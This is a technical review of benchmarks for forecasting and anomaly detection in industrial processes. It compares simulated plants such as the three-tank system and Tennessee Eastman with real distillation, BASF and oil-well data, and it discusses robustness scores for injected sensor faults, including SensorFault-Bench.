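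Fine-tuning improved TCN-FAE less than the other networks in Scenarios 5 to 7, and in Scenario 4 it raised the error from 1.28 to 1.49. Most of the networks got worse at the start of fine-tuning and quickly recovered, but TCN-FAE often did not recover. Windmann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the narrow code in the middle of the network, or the fact that it has to reconstruct its input while it learns to forecast.

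The three-tank study also concludes that fine-tuning a network from a related task might take fewer resources than training a new one. The experiment supports this only in part, because it did not include fresh networks trained on the new scenarios for the same 50 epochs. The results therefore don't show how much of the recovery came from knowledge of the old scenario and how much from the new data. An operator also can't fine-tune a model until the plant has run in the new way for a while, so fine-tuning doesn't help the first time both valves open.

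### A learned timetable

Scenario 6 restores the seven-phase cycle by adding an idle phase to Scenario 5. This cut the MLP's error from 6.01 to 1.27 and the GRU's from 4.79 to 1.28. All seven errors fell, by between 48% and 79%.

Windmann and colleagues conclude that the networks had, to a significant degree, learned the cyclic structure of the simulation. An idle phase might be easy to forecast because nothing moves, but it takes up one seventh of the cycle, so even perfect forecasts of it would have lowered the average error by only about 14% if the other phases had stayed as hard as before.

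The order of the phases shows how this could produce such large errors. In the standard scenario, tank 3 empties and then tank 1 fills to begin the next cycle. In Scenario 5, both happen at once, and tanks 1 and 2 mix immediately afterward. A network that relies on the timetable will forecast, when tank 3 empties, that tank 1 is about to fill. When that filling is due, tank 1 is already full and draining into tank 2, so the forecast is wrong about both the merged phase and the next one.

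The study's experiments with data augmentation (extra training on altered copies of the data) support the same conclusion. Time warping randomly stretches and compresses the time axis, which makes phase lengths less regular. It lowered the error in Scenario 5 for all seven networks. The GRU's error fell from 4.79 to 2.03 and TCN-FAE's from 6.47 to 2.10, probably because networks rely less on a fixed 50-step rhythm when their training data no longer follow one. However, time warping also raised the clean error by 47% to 95%. Under sensor faults, four networks improved and three got worse.

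Added noise had almost the opposite effect. It lowered the error under sensor faults for five networks, most of all for the Transformer (15.55 to 9.40) and the TCN (5.65 to 2.97). But in Scenario 5 the error rose for five networks, including the GRU (4.79 to 5.64) and the Transformer (4.13 to 5.48). This would be expected if noisy training data make a network give less weight to unusual readings of every kind. Windmann and colleagues advise against adding noise indiscriminately.

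### Phase changes that the levels do not announce

A network that relies on the timetable may have had no alternative, because the networks most likely received only the three water levels as inputs. The study's diagram of the plant labels the inflows "unobservable" and the water levels "observable", and Windmann and colleagues never mention giving the networks the valve settings, past or planned. The guide to their code, which Windmann, Steude and Niggemann published as *Robust ML for CPS*, explains how to generate the data and train the networks but does not list the inputs.

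If so, a network cannot work out the correct answer to part of the test. Suppose the levels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, as in the earlier worked example, and all valves are closed. If the operator opens the valve between tanks 1 and 2, the level in tank 2 will rise at a rate of 0.063. If the operator also opens the valve between tanks 2 and 3, it will rise at 0.013. The readings up to that moment are identical in both cases, so even someone who knew the tank equations perfectly could not predict the rate without knowing the operator's plan.

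This affects a large share of what the networks had to predict. Phases and forecasts are both 50 steps long and the windows start at random, so on average about half of each forecast lies beyond the next phase change. Once both valves are open, a forecaster that knew the equations could detect this from the movement of the levels and predict the levels until the phase ends. After that, the levels depend on the timetable.

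A network could not infer the new schedule from its input either. In Scenario 5 the cycle lasts 300 steps, the combined length of the 250-step window and the 50-step forecast. When the merged phase is about to begin, the window therefore contains no earlier example of it.

The errors in Scenarios 5 to 7 thus come both from modelling the water flow imperfectly and from lacking information about what the operator will do next. Windmann and colleagues expected that a model which fully captured the physics would forecast these scenarios better, and it probably would, but not perfectly. The study has no reference forecaster built from the true equations and given only the levels, which would have shown how much of the error was unavoidable. The benchmark could easily be changed to give every model the planned pump and valve settings, which are often available in advance in a real plant's controller.

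### Why unseen combinations remain undetermined

Even with the valve settings, the training data would not settle what happens when both connecting valves open. Let u be 1 when the valve between tanks 1 and 2 is open and 0 when it is closed, and let v do the same for the valve between tanks 2 and 3. Write a for the flow through the first valve when it is open and b for the flow through the second. A model could then describe the level in tank 2 as

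dh₂/dt = u · a − v · b + u · v · c

The last term matters only when both valves are open. In the simulated plant c is zero, because the two flows add up. But the valves are never open at the same time in the training data, so u · v is always zero and any value of c fits equally well. With both valves open and the levels above, a model with c = 0 correctly predicts that tank 2 rises at 0.013, while a model with c = −0.1 predicts that it falls at 0.087. The two models have exactly the same training error, and more training cycles of this kind would not change that.

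A nonzero value could also make sense. If one pump fed two pipes, opening the valve on one could lower the pressure in the other, and the combined flow would differ from the sum of the separate flows. A model that gets Scenario 7 right therefore relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the data, which is that the valves act independently.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved a related result for systems that can settle into more than one long-term pattern. For example, a ball in a landscape with two valleys can come to rest in either one, depending on where it starts. The starting points that lead to one valley form its basin. Göring and colleagues showed that if a researcher observes only some of the basins and requires only that the model be smooth, infinitely many models reproduce the observed basins perfectly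 but still have at least a fixed amount of error in the others. Changing the measure of error used in training does not avoid this.

Experiments by Göring and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained three common types of model, 50 times each, on data from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a standard textbook system that here has two resting states. The models reproduced that basin but failed on the other, however much data from the first they were trained on. The same architectures could learn both basins when the data covered both. The researchers then took 20 networks that already described both basins and retrained them on one. The error on the other basin rose about 20-fold while the error on the first stayed much the same, so the training procedure had moved the networks away from a solution that generalised.

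The theoretical remedy is to assume more about the form of the system's equation. Some methods build an equation from a list of candidate terms that the researcher supplies, such as h, h² and √h, and keep only the few needed to fit the data. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, a single recorded trajectory is usually enough to recover the behaviour in every basin. When they left a necessary term off the list, the method failed outside the training region.

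Their theorem covers unseen starting points under fixed equations, so it applies to unseen valve settings only by analogy. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the three-tank study because it covers families of systems that share their equations but differ in a control parameter, such as a flow rate. It examines why learned models fail when that parameter leaves the range of the training data.

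One reason is that a parameter in a physical system typically affects one or a few mechanisms, whereas a network allows it to affect everything. The training data determine only some of these dependencies. The rest do no visible harm inside the training range, but their effect can grow in proportion to the distance from it. Trede and colleagues therefore penalise unnecessary dependencies during training. They also use separate internal variables for where the system settles and how it moves nearby. With these changes, their models predicted new kinds of behaviour without any data from the new range.

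Trede and colleagues focus on equations in which the control parameter only multiplies a term, a form they say covers many physical systems. The tank equations have this form, and each term contains at most one valve coefficient. A model restricted to such equations does not contain c, so it cannot get c wrong.

### Networks that treat each control separately

Bansal, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization in Neural Networks-based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models*, had already tested whether a milder assumption was enough. Their networks received the future control settings as well as the past readings, so every change was given in advance. They tested whether the networks could forecast the effect of control combinations that were missing from the training data.

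One test involved forecasting two currents in a simulated electric motor with two control voltages. The voltages always had the same sign in the training data but opposite signs in the test data. Each voltage stayed within the range seen in training, and only the combination was new, much like the two open valves in Scenario 7.

Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network, which processes both controls together, with three modular ones. The simplest modular network merely gives each control its own encoder, a small sub-network that summarises the recent history of that control. The other two also divide up the part of the network that predicts the next state. The errors are averages over ten training runs:

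| Network | Error on familiar combinations | Error on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| Separate encoders only | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Separate encoders, divided prediction, shared decoder | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Separate encoders, divided prediction, separate decoders | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The ordinary network's error rose almost 14-fold, while the modular networks lost little accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from the separate encoders, which are a small change to the design.

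A second set of tests on artificial data helps to explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues correlated two controls in the training data, and in some versions one of the controls had no influence on one of the outputs. When they disturbed that control, the ordinary network's error rose sharply, so it had learned a connection that existed only because the two controls usually moved together. The network with separate encoders and an undivided prediction stage handled small disturbances well but got gradually worse as they grew. The fully divided networks performed best.

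These results do not contradict the argument about c. The ordinary network and the modular ones fitted the familiar data about equally well, but they performed differently on new combinations because of the structure that the designers had built in. That structure also suited the tests, because the equations behind the artificial data add the contributions of the two controls and have no term that contains both. In a plant where two controls interact strongly, a network that separated them too strictly could do worse than an ordinary one.

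Windmann and colleagues cite this work and suggest testing modular and causal models in future work. None of their seven networks was modular in this sense.

### The limits of the experiment

Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that their plant is simple and predictable. It has no control loops, so a false reading never makes a controller open the wrong valve, and it has no discrete sensor values, such as a switch that reports only open or closed. They recommend adding both.

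They also qualify their verdict on Transformers. A Transformer compares every time step with every other, so a window of 250 steps requires 62,500 comparisons in each attention pass. Even fairly small Transformers reached the limits of the study's graphics processor. The study therefore shows that small Transformers trained on 1,000 windows did badly in 2023, but not how larger or newer ones would do.

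The tables report one error for each network and scenario, without the spread across repeated training runs. The gap between 0.98 and 15.55 under sensor faults is too wide to dismiss, although repeated runs might change its size. The gap between 0.28 and 0.33 on clean data could easily be due to chance. With only 100 test windows, a few very bad forecasts could dominate the average error.

No later study appears to have repeated the seven scenarios with other networks. In 2025 Windmann and colleagues cited their earlier experiment but used six recorded datasets instead, arguing that tests on synthetic or idealised data might hide weaknesses that would show up in real plants.

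## The case for data from real plants

Some of the strongest critics of simulated benchmarks belong to Deep Learning on Sparse Chemical Process Data, a German research unit of chemical engineers and computer scientists. With partners at BASF, its members published *NoBOOM* because real process data are usually proprietary and simulated data, in their view, are "generally not a sufficient replacement". They object to judging methods on simulated data alone when companies will use those methods in real plants, but they do not reject simulation altogether, and some of them have simulated one of the unit's own plants.

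### What developers do not think to simulate

A simulator contains only the faults and irregularities that its developers thought of. More accurate equations don't fully solve this problem, because developers have to know about an irregularity before they can add it.

*Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, by Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, describes a distillation plant that behaves irregularly even when nothing is wrong. One temperature oscillates steadily because a simple controller regulates the liquid level. The feed rate drifts because the feed pump has only a hand-operated valve. The product scales produce spikes and outliers. All of this counts as normal in their data. Someone simulating the plant from textbook equations could easily leave it out, and a detector trained on that simulation might raise an alarm at every spike.

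A plant's normal operation also changes over time. Ji and Sun (2022), in *A Review on Data-Driven Process Monitoring Methods*, point out that companies adjust production to market prices and new regulations, and that equipment ages. A detector trained only on old operating conditions will wrongly flag new ones as faults. Training on more of the plant's history can cause the opposite error, because the detector learns to treat any unnoticed faults in the old logs as normal. Ji and Sun call defining normal operation one of the most important and time-consuming tasks in building a monitoring model. Simulation developers avoid most of this work because they decide what is normal when they write the simulation.

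Researchers also tune their methods to the benchmark by choosing the settings that score best on the same few standard faults, which *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* warns can inflate the results. The paper cites an LSTM autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs a series of readings. It reached an F1 score above 0.93 on the Tennessee Eastman process without any training. A high score on this benchmark may therefore reflect very little knowledge of the plant.

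### Noise, control and the shape of faults

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* also compares the simulated process with the real distillation plant. Sensor noise is roughly 0.1% in the simulation and 0.5% to 2% in the plant, which is 5 to 20 times as high.

This difference can delay an alarm. Suppose a fault shifts a reading by 0.3%. If the typical random error is 0.1%, the shift is three times as large and stands out in a single reading. If the error is 1%, an engineer has to average about 100 readings to see the shift equally clearly, assuming the errors are independent. At the real plant's rate of one reading every 30 seconds, that takes 50 minutes. However, the noise level is the easiest difference to remove, since anyone running a simulation can raise it.

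The faults also look different. In the *Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues plot a pressure reading from each plant during a fault. In the simulation, the pressure drops sharply, overshoots, oscillates and settles around a new level. In the real plant, it falls and fluctuates more for a while, then returns to its old level. A detector that misses the start of the simulated fault can still catch it from the new level, which lasts until the end of the run. In the real plant, the detector has to raise the alarm before the fault is over. These are only two examples, but they show why a fault is easier to detect when it never ends.

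Some of the criticism applies to the usual Tennessee Eastman dataset and not to simulation in general. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* objects that the faults are step changes and that the data cover a single operating point. But only seven of the 20 faults are documented as sudden steps, and Reinartz and colleagues have since simulated six operating modes. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* also says the simulated process is often "open-loop", meaning that no controller responds to the fault, but its supporting information describes a normal run of the simulation as typical closed-loop behaviour.

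The more basic complaint in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* is that the Tennessee Eastman data remain essentially deterministic even with artificial noise, because they come from a model that includes only some features of real processes. The research unit had obtained excellent results on these data with advanced detectors, but very poor results when it tried the same methods on its batch distillation plant. It called these tests preliminary and gave no scores, but *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* later measured a large drop for 30 methods on the unit's other distillation plant.

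### A running process at BASF

*NoBOOM* also contains data from university plants, but the BASF data come closest to the conditions in which a company would use a detector. BASF runs the process to make a product, not to test algorithms. Its anomalies presumably arose on their own, since companies generally do not let anyone cause faults in production for research.

These data are also the least well documented. The researchers state that they cannot share every detail of the process, and *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* notes that the BASF data come with substantially less metadata and fewer annotations than the university data. A researcher can still use them to test whether a detector raises an alarm at the right time. But without knowing what the sensors measure and how the equipment fits together, it is much harder to find out why the detector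 raised a false alarm or to judge whether it identified the correct cause.

*NoBOOM* also examines its datasets for triviality and bias, two common weaknesses of anomaly-detection benchmarks. An anomaly is trivial if a very simple rule, such as a fixed limit on one sensor, can find it. A dataset is biased if, for example, its anomalies always come near the end of a recording, because a detector could then score well by raising the alarm late in every run. Real data can have both weaknesses, so a dataset is not a good test just because it comes from a real plant.

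### A continuous distillation plant

The other open data come from distillation, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The components that evaporate most easily rise through a column and condense at the top, while the others collect at the bottom.

Muraleedharan and colleagues recorded their data on a small continuous plant at the Straubing campus of the Technical University of Munich. The plant has two columns, 38 sensors and 11 controllers, and can run for days at a time. Ferre and colleagues originally built it to produce a fuel additive. The research unit combined records from that project with new experiments and released them as *Steady state time series data from a continuous distillation plant* (2025).

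| Process | Normal runs | Runs with anomalies | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water only, one column | 4 | 8 | 520 |
| Butanol and water, two columns | 3 | 6 | 80 |
| Fuel additive, one column, with chemical reactions | 4 | 3 | 30 |

The 28 runs total 630 hours, or 75,600 time points at one reading every 30 seconds. Runs with only water make up 83% of this time. They were safe enough to do overnight and by remote control, but they involve no separation because the column contains only one substance. The two processes that resemble industrial production provide only 110 hours.

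Some anomalies occurred on their own, including clogged pipes, unstable liquid levels and crashes of the control software. The researchers caused others on purpose:

| Fault | How the researchers caused it |
|---|---|
| Clogged pipe | Partly closed a hand valve, then reopened it when the liquid level reached a safety limit |
| Overheating | Gradually raised the temperature of the heating oil by 10 °C |
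| Failing cooling | Warmed the coolant or shut off the cooling water |
| Faulty level sensor | Loosened the pipes leading to the sensor or changed its connection settings |

Unlike the Tennessee Eastman process and HAI-CPS, these data therefore include sensor faults as well as process faults.

The researchers knew when each fault they induced began and which sensor it affected. They found the spontaneous anomalies afterwards by inspecting plots of the data and applying thresholds based on thermodynamics, the operating settings and the operator's experience. These labels are less certain, especially when a fault develops slowly. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* argues that labelling errors can't explain the low scores on these data because the start and end of each anomaly are known. That argument holds for the induced faults but is much weaker for the spontaneous ones.

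The release discloses most details about the plant, including a description of each sensor, the operating conditions, and the cause of each anomaly where the researchers knew it. But they removed all start-ups and shutdowns, so nobody can use the data to test whether a detector would raise false alarms during those phases.

### A batch plant with 119 experiments

A batch plant starts with a fixed amount of liquid and distils it until little is left or the time runs out. Its temperatures and concentrations therefore change during normal operation, which makes anomalies harder to define than in a plant that runs steadily.

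The research unit's batch plant is a glass apparatus with a two-litre heated vessel at the bottom. The researchers used three mixtures in 119 experiments, 40 normal and 79 with anomalies. Each experiment lasted one to eight hours. The researchers recorded 18 sensors and 13 actuators every second, which produced more than a million time steps. Many experiments also have video and sound recordings of the plant and measurements of the chemical composition.

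The researchers caused most of the anomalies on purpose, usually for 2 to 20 minutes at a time. They changed the settings of heaters, pumps and valves, corrupted sensor signals with noise or drift, and added or removed substances, such as a foaming agent. A few anomalies were unintended. In one experiment, a fault in the cooling-water supply caused the heated vessel to run dry, and the researchers had to shut the plant down.

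Most experiments with an anomaly have a matching one without it. The match is less exact than one made by restarting a simulation from a saved state, but it helps researchers distinguish the effects of the anomaly from the normal course of a batch.

The labels for the induced faults divide each one into stages, as do those from the continuous plant:

- 0: normal operation
- 1: the fault has begun, but no sensor shows it yet
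- 2: the effects are visible in the data
- 3: the researchers have removed the cause, but the effects remain

In one experiment, the researchers raised the pressure setting at 14:55:05, the effect became visible at 14:55:31, and they restored the setting at 14:58:00. No detector could have found the fault from the readings in the first 26 seconds, so a tester can leave that period out of the score. The usual Tennessee Eastman labels mark only when a fault begins, so a detector loses points for every sample before the fault's effects appear.

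The main limitation is that the researchers chose most of the faults, just as the developers of a simulation do, so a type of fault they did not think of is missing from their data unless it happened by accident. But they did not have to calculate the consequences of each fault. To include foaming, they only had to add the agent and record what happened, whereas a developer has to understand foam well enough to write equations for it. The research unit's simulated copy of the batch plant could not reproduce the foaming or the corrupted sensor signals, and it covered only 36 of the 71 anomalies with a confirmed cause.

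The database omits the operators' names but gives full details of the plant. Its anomaly labels cover only the main operating phase, not start-up or shutdown.

### Why real data remain scarce

Chemical companies record enormous amounts of data but rarely publish them. According to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, the data contain sensitive information about a plant's instruments, operating conditions and control strategies. Muraleedharan and colleagues list several studies that used data from real chemical plants and note that none of them released the data.

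Companies can remove identifying information before they share data, but doing so also removes much of what researchers need. Muraleedharan and colleagues would like a dataset to include a diagram of the plant, the properties of the chemicals and the operators' notes on each anomaly. These are the details most likely to reveal how the company makes its product.

Researchers with access to a company's archive would still find few anomalies in it, because engineers design plants to run safely and steadily. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* reports that those few are often poorly documented. Safety, regulation and cost generally prevent companies from causing faults on purpose to collect more.

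A university can cause faults more freely because its plants are small, but the work is slow. Before each batch experiment, the researchers sealed the empty plant and tested it for leaks. Whenever they changed mixtures, they also had to clean the plant and dry it under vacuum for 6 to 12 hours. A simulation can produce thousands of runs in that time.

Induced faults also make anomalies far more common than in production. In the test data from the continuous plant, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* counts between 25% and 41% of time steps as anomalous. These data are useful for testing which faults a detector catches, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it would raise a false alarm during months of normal operation.

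The scarcity of data from real plants affects machine learning more than older monitoring methods. Engineers use data mainly to test the older methods, but a neural network also needs large amounts of it for training.

### How many methods reach real data

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* reports that only 12% of the methods in one survey had been applied to real industrial data, mainly because of confidentiality and limited public availability. It attributes the figure to "Cheng et al.", but Cheng Ji and Wei Sun wrote the survey.

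Ji and Sun searched five years of publications in the Web of Science for "chemical process monitoring" and "data-driven". They found that 12% of the studies applied their methods to real industrial processes. Most of the others used simulations, such as the Tennessee Eastman process or a penicillin fermentation.

The number is therefore correct, but Ji and Sun explained it differently. They took it as a sign of the "huge difficulty" of monitoring industrial processes. Confidentiality may well be part of the reason, but their count doesn't show whether researchers had no access to real data or had methods that failed on it. The count also covers only studies that matched two search terms, and it predates the datasets the research unit released in 2025. It doesn't show how many methods companies use either, since researchers can test a method on industrial records without installing it in a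 plant.

### Real, simulated and hand-drawn oil wells

The Brazilian oil company Petrobras faced the same shortage of faults and responded by combining real and artificial examples. Its *3W dataset* (2019) covers rare, undesirable events in oil wells. Some examples come from sensors in real wells, some from a simulator, and the rest from experts who drew by hand how the readings would change during an event.

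The first release contained 1,984 examples with eight variables. According to *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, Petrobras has since added 24 real wells and 20 variables, bringing the totals to 42 wells and 27 variables, and had experts review the labels. The dataset now covers ten types of event.

An early guide to the *3W Dataset* proposes two benchmarks, and the first measures the impact of using simulated and hand-drawn examples. One way to measure this is to train one model on real examples only and another on all three kinds, then test both on real wells left out of both training sets. If the model trained on all three kinds does better, the artificial examples contain something useful that the real ones lack.

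The test set should contain only real examples. If most examples of an event came from the simulator, a model could learn to identify the event by the simulator's unusually smooth curves. It would score well on a test set that mixed real and simulated examples but might fail the first time the event occurred in a real well.

Even a clear improvement would show only that simulated data are useful for training. They could still be unsuitable for testing, because the model that performs best on them may not be the one an operator should choose. To check, a researcher could test several models on simulated and real examples of the same events and see whether the same models perform best on both.

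## The case for adding artificial faults to recorded data

A tester can also combine the two approaches by adding simulated faults to readings from a real process. The readings contain the process's actual noise and operating habits, as well as irregularities that simulation developers don't think of. Because the tester adds the faults, their type, size and starting time are known, which is rarely true of faults in plant logs.

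Artificial faults can be added to recorded data because a sensor fault need not affect the process. If a level sensor sticks and nobody acts on its reading, the water level changes as it would have without the fault. A tester can therefore falsify the readings that a forecaster receives and still use the unaltered recording of the next hours as the correct answer. Every test window then has two versions that differ only in the fault. A simulation can also produce such pairs by restoring a saved state, but it needs equations for the whole plant.

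The three researchers who wrote the three-tank study adopted the method of adding artificial faults to recorded data in 2025, and two of them, Alexander Windmann and Oliver Niggemann, extended it in 2026. The simulated tanks also tested generalisation, which the new method does not.

### How the 2025 score works

The framework that Windmann and colleagues published in 2025 turns a model's response to faults into a single number, in four steps.

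1. **Disturb the input.** A disturbance has a severity s between 0 and 1, where 0 changes nothing and 1 is the strongest realistic intensity. For example, the noise disturbance replaces the readings X with X + s · Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The readings are standardised beforehand, so a severity of 0.5 adds noise half as large as a sensor's usual variation.
2. **Compare the errors.** The relative performance is the clean error divided by the error on the disturbed window. A value of 1 means that the fault did no harm, and 0.5 means that it doubled the error.
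3. **Integrate over severity.** The tester raises s from 0 to 1, takes the area under the curve of relative performance, and averages it over the test windows. If the error grows steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, the relative performance at severity s is 1/(1 + s), and the area is ln 2, or 0.69.
4. **Multiply.** The overall score is the product of the scores for all the disturbances.

Because the scores are multiplied, one complete failure brings the overall score close to zero, whereas an average would reduce its effect. Small losses also compound, so ten disturbance scores of 0.9 give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Windmann and colleagues considered using the lowest score instead, but that would ignore moderate losses under the other disturbances.

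Each of the ten disturbances affects 10% of the sensors. Eight are a constant drift, a fading signal, noise, a flat reading, a gap in the data, sampling that is too fast, sampling that is too slow, and a single outlier. The other two affect discrete sensors, such as one that reports a valve as open or closed. In one, the sensor reports an invalid state, and in the other, it flips back and forth between two valid states.

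### The most accurate model was the least robust

Windmann and colleagues tested nine architectures on six datasets. Besides SKAB and SWaT, these cover the electricity consumption of 321 customers, drinking-water quality in Germany, and an electricity transformer at two time resolutions. Each model used 90 time steps to forecast the next 30. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models to find good settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the six datasets.

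| Model | Type | Test error (MSE) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.26 ± 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.25 |
| Informer | Transformer | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 0.47 ± 0.27 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.36 ± 0.21 | 0.47 ± 0.26 |
| RIMs | Recurrent, in modules | 0.39 ± 0.23 | 0.59 ± 0.29 |
| MLP | Fully connected | 0.39 ± 0.25 | 0.46 ± 0.25 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.44 ± 0.28 | 0.45 ± 0.28 |
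| GRU | Recurrent | 0.46 ± 0.32 | 0.59 ± 0.35 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.50 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.72 ± 0.73 | 0.52 ± 0.38 |

DLinear, which splits each series into a trend and a remainder and forecasts both with weighted sums, had the lowest error and the lowest robustness. The LSTM, an older relative of the GRU, had the highest robustness and the second-highest error. Windmann and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks did well because they give more weight to recent readings, so a fault early in the window affects the forecast less. Mamba had the fourth-highest robustness score of the nine, although they write that it did poorly on both error and robustness.

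The differences between models are smaller than they look. Ten equal disturbance scores of 0.956 multiply to the LSTM's 0.64, and ten of 0.88 multiply to DLinear's 0.28. The scores also vary widely between datasets. The LSTM's standard deviation of 0.34 is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models, so the models could easily rank differently on a particular plant.

Missing data degraded the forecasts most overall, but this result is harder to interpret. When the tester removes a stretch of readings, the model has to forecast from the most recent ones left, so the clean and disturbed errors are measured on different parts of the recording. At some severities, removing more data improved the forecasts, which Windmann and colleagues attribute to the data's periodicity.

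### Relative and absolute robustness

Like degradation, the score measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps during a fault, not how accurate it is. A model whose error rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a relative performance of 0.5. A model whose error rises from 0.5 to 0.6 scores higher, at 0.83, even though its forecasts during the fault are less accurate.

Scoring models relative to their clean error also favours inaccurate ones. If a fault added the same 0.2 to every model's error, DLinear's relative performance would be 0.26/0.46, or 0.57, and the LSTM's would be 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. This probably explains part of the inverse relation in the table, but it can't explain all of it, because Mamba has by far the highest error but not the highest score.

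The 2025 formula also divides the errors for each window separately and then averages the results, which gives easy windows a great deal of influence. For example, if two windows have clean errors of 0.01 and 1, and a fault adds 0.1 to each, the relative performances are 0.09 and 0.91. Their average is 0.5, as if the fault had doubled the error, although the total error has risen by only 20%.

### SensorFault-Bench

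Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, changed the scoring. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, averages the errors over all test windows before dividing them, and it never alters the stretch to be forecast. It also reports three numbers for each model instead of one:

- the clean error
- the worst-scenario degradation, which is the highest degradation in any of the scenarios
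- the fault-time error, which is the model's MSE in that worst scenario

The benchmark uses four hourly datasets. One model input always covers 96 hours.

| Dataset | Source | Input channels | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | Air-quality station | 12 | Fine dust for 6 hours |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | Wind turbine | 65 | Power output for 6 hours |
| ETTh1 | Electricity transformer | 7 | All channels for 96 hours |
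| Traffic | Road sensors near San Francisco | 862 | All channels for 96 hours |

None of the four comes from a chemical plant or a waterworks, and only the turbine and the transformer are industrial equipment.

Windmann and colleagues chose eight faults that earlier studies had documented in real sensor systems:

| Class | Scenario | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Readings too high by 0.75 standard deviations |
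| Value | Attenuation | Signal reduced to 25% of its size |
| Value | Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Value | Spike | One reading too high by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Timing | Stretched time | Half the window runs at one fifth of its speed |
| Timing | Compressed time | Half the window runs at ten times its speed, and the last value fills the remainder |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | A reading frozen for almost the whole window |
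| Availability | Missing data | All channels frozen for about half the window |

Windmann and colleagues draw a random severity between 0 and 1 for each of 10,000 test windows. In every scenario except missing data, higher severity also means more faulty channels, up to half of all channels. They average the error over all severities in each scenario, then use the average from the worst scenario. Averaging over the scenarios would have treated a spike and a system-wide outage as equally common, and they had no evidence for that.

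The Traffic data show why they report the fault-time error as well as the degradation. PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments, had a clean error of 0.453 and a fault-time error of 0.759, a degradation of 1.68. A naive forecaster that repeats the previous day went from 1.270 to 1.537, a degradation of 1.21. The naive forecaster is more robust by degradation alone, but its fault-time error is about twice as large as PatchTST's.

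A test on the transformer data shows the same effect within one model. PatchTST forecast the oil temperature for the next 6 hours and for the next 96. The worst fault raised its error from 0.018 to 0.112 in the short forecast and from 0.111 to 0.195 in the long one. Both errors rose by about 0.09, but the degradation is 6.2 for the short forecast and 1.8 for the long one.

### Where clean error misled

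Most developers choose a forecaster by its clean error. This table shows which of the seven forecasters in SensorFault-Bench did best by each measure.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | GRU (0.281) | TSMixer (1.15) | GRU (0.352) |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | ModernTCN (0.336) | GRU (1.06) | GRU (0.368) |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST (0.431) | GRU (1.06) | DLinear (0.548) |
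| Traffic | PatchTST (0.453) | DLinear (1.18) | ModernTCN (0.728) |

The model with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest error during faults on only one dataset, Beijing Air Tiantan. Windmann and colleagues conclude that error on clean data can hide a sharp loss of accuracy. When they retrained the networks from two other random starting points, the model with the lowest error stayed the same in all twelve cases.

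However, the mistake would have been small on the other three datasets, where the model with the lowest clean error had a fault-time error only 3% to 8% higher than the best model's. Whether the same model has the lowest error with and without faults also depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, lowering the average severity from one half to one third, ModernTCN had the lowest fault-time error on the turbine data and PatchTST had the lowest on the traffic data. With this weighting, the model with the lowest clean error also had the lowest fault-time error on three of the four datasets.

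A much stronger example came from retraining PatchTST on the Beijing data. From three random starting points, the same procedure produced models with almost identical clean errors and very different responses to faults:

| Training run | Clean error | Worst-scenario degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.338 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 1.35 |

Windmann and colleagues looked more closely at the second run, in which they had tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Fourteen settings came within 3% of that error. Four of them combined a large internal representation with a fast learning rate, and spikes raised their errors 2.4-fold on average. For the other ten, noise was the worst fault and the average degradation was 1.3-fold. The two groups had practically equal errors on clean data, so only injecting faults could distinguish them. By chance, the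 setting they had kept was also the most fragile of the fourteen.

The best argument for adding artificial faults to recorded data is probably that, in this benchmark, choosing between versions of the same architecture by their error on fault-free data could more than double the error during a fault. Choosing between different architectures this way did little harm.

### Pretrained models

Amazon trained Chronos-2, a foundation model for time series, on a large collection of data so that users can apply it to new series without retraining it. The other networks in SensorFault-Bench learned from each dataset's own history.

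On the two datasets with a single forecast target, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as repeating the last measured value. Its clean error was 0.349 on the Beijing data and 0.401 on the turbine data, compared with 0.353 and 0.389 for repeating the last value. Its degradation was the second lowest on both, but a forecaster with a high clean error has less accuracy to lose. On ETTh1 and Traffic, it had the highest degradation of the seven forecasters (1.45 and 1.91).

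Stuck sensors did the most damage there. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from the context whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a quiet process, whereas a network trained on years of local traffic has learned that readings from a busy road don't stay constant for days. They did not test this explanation.

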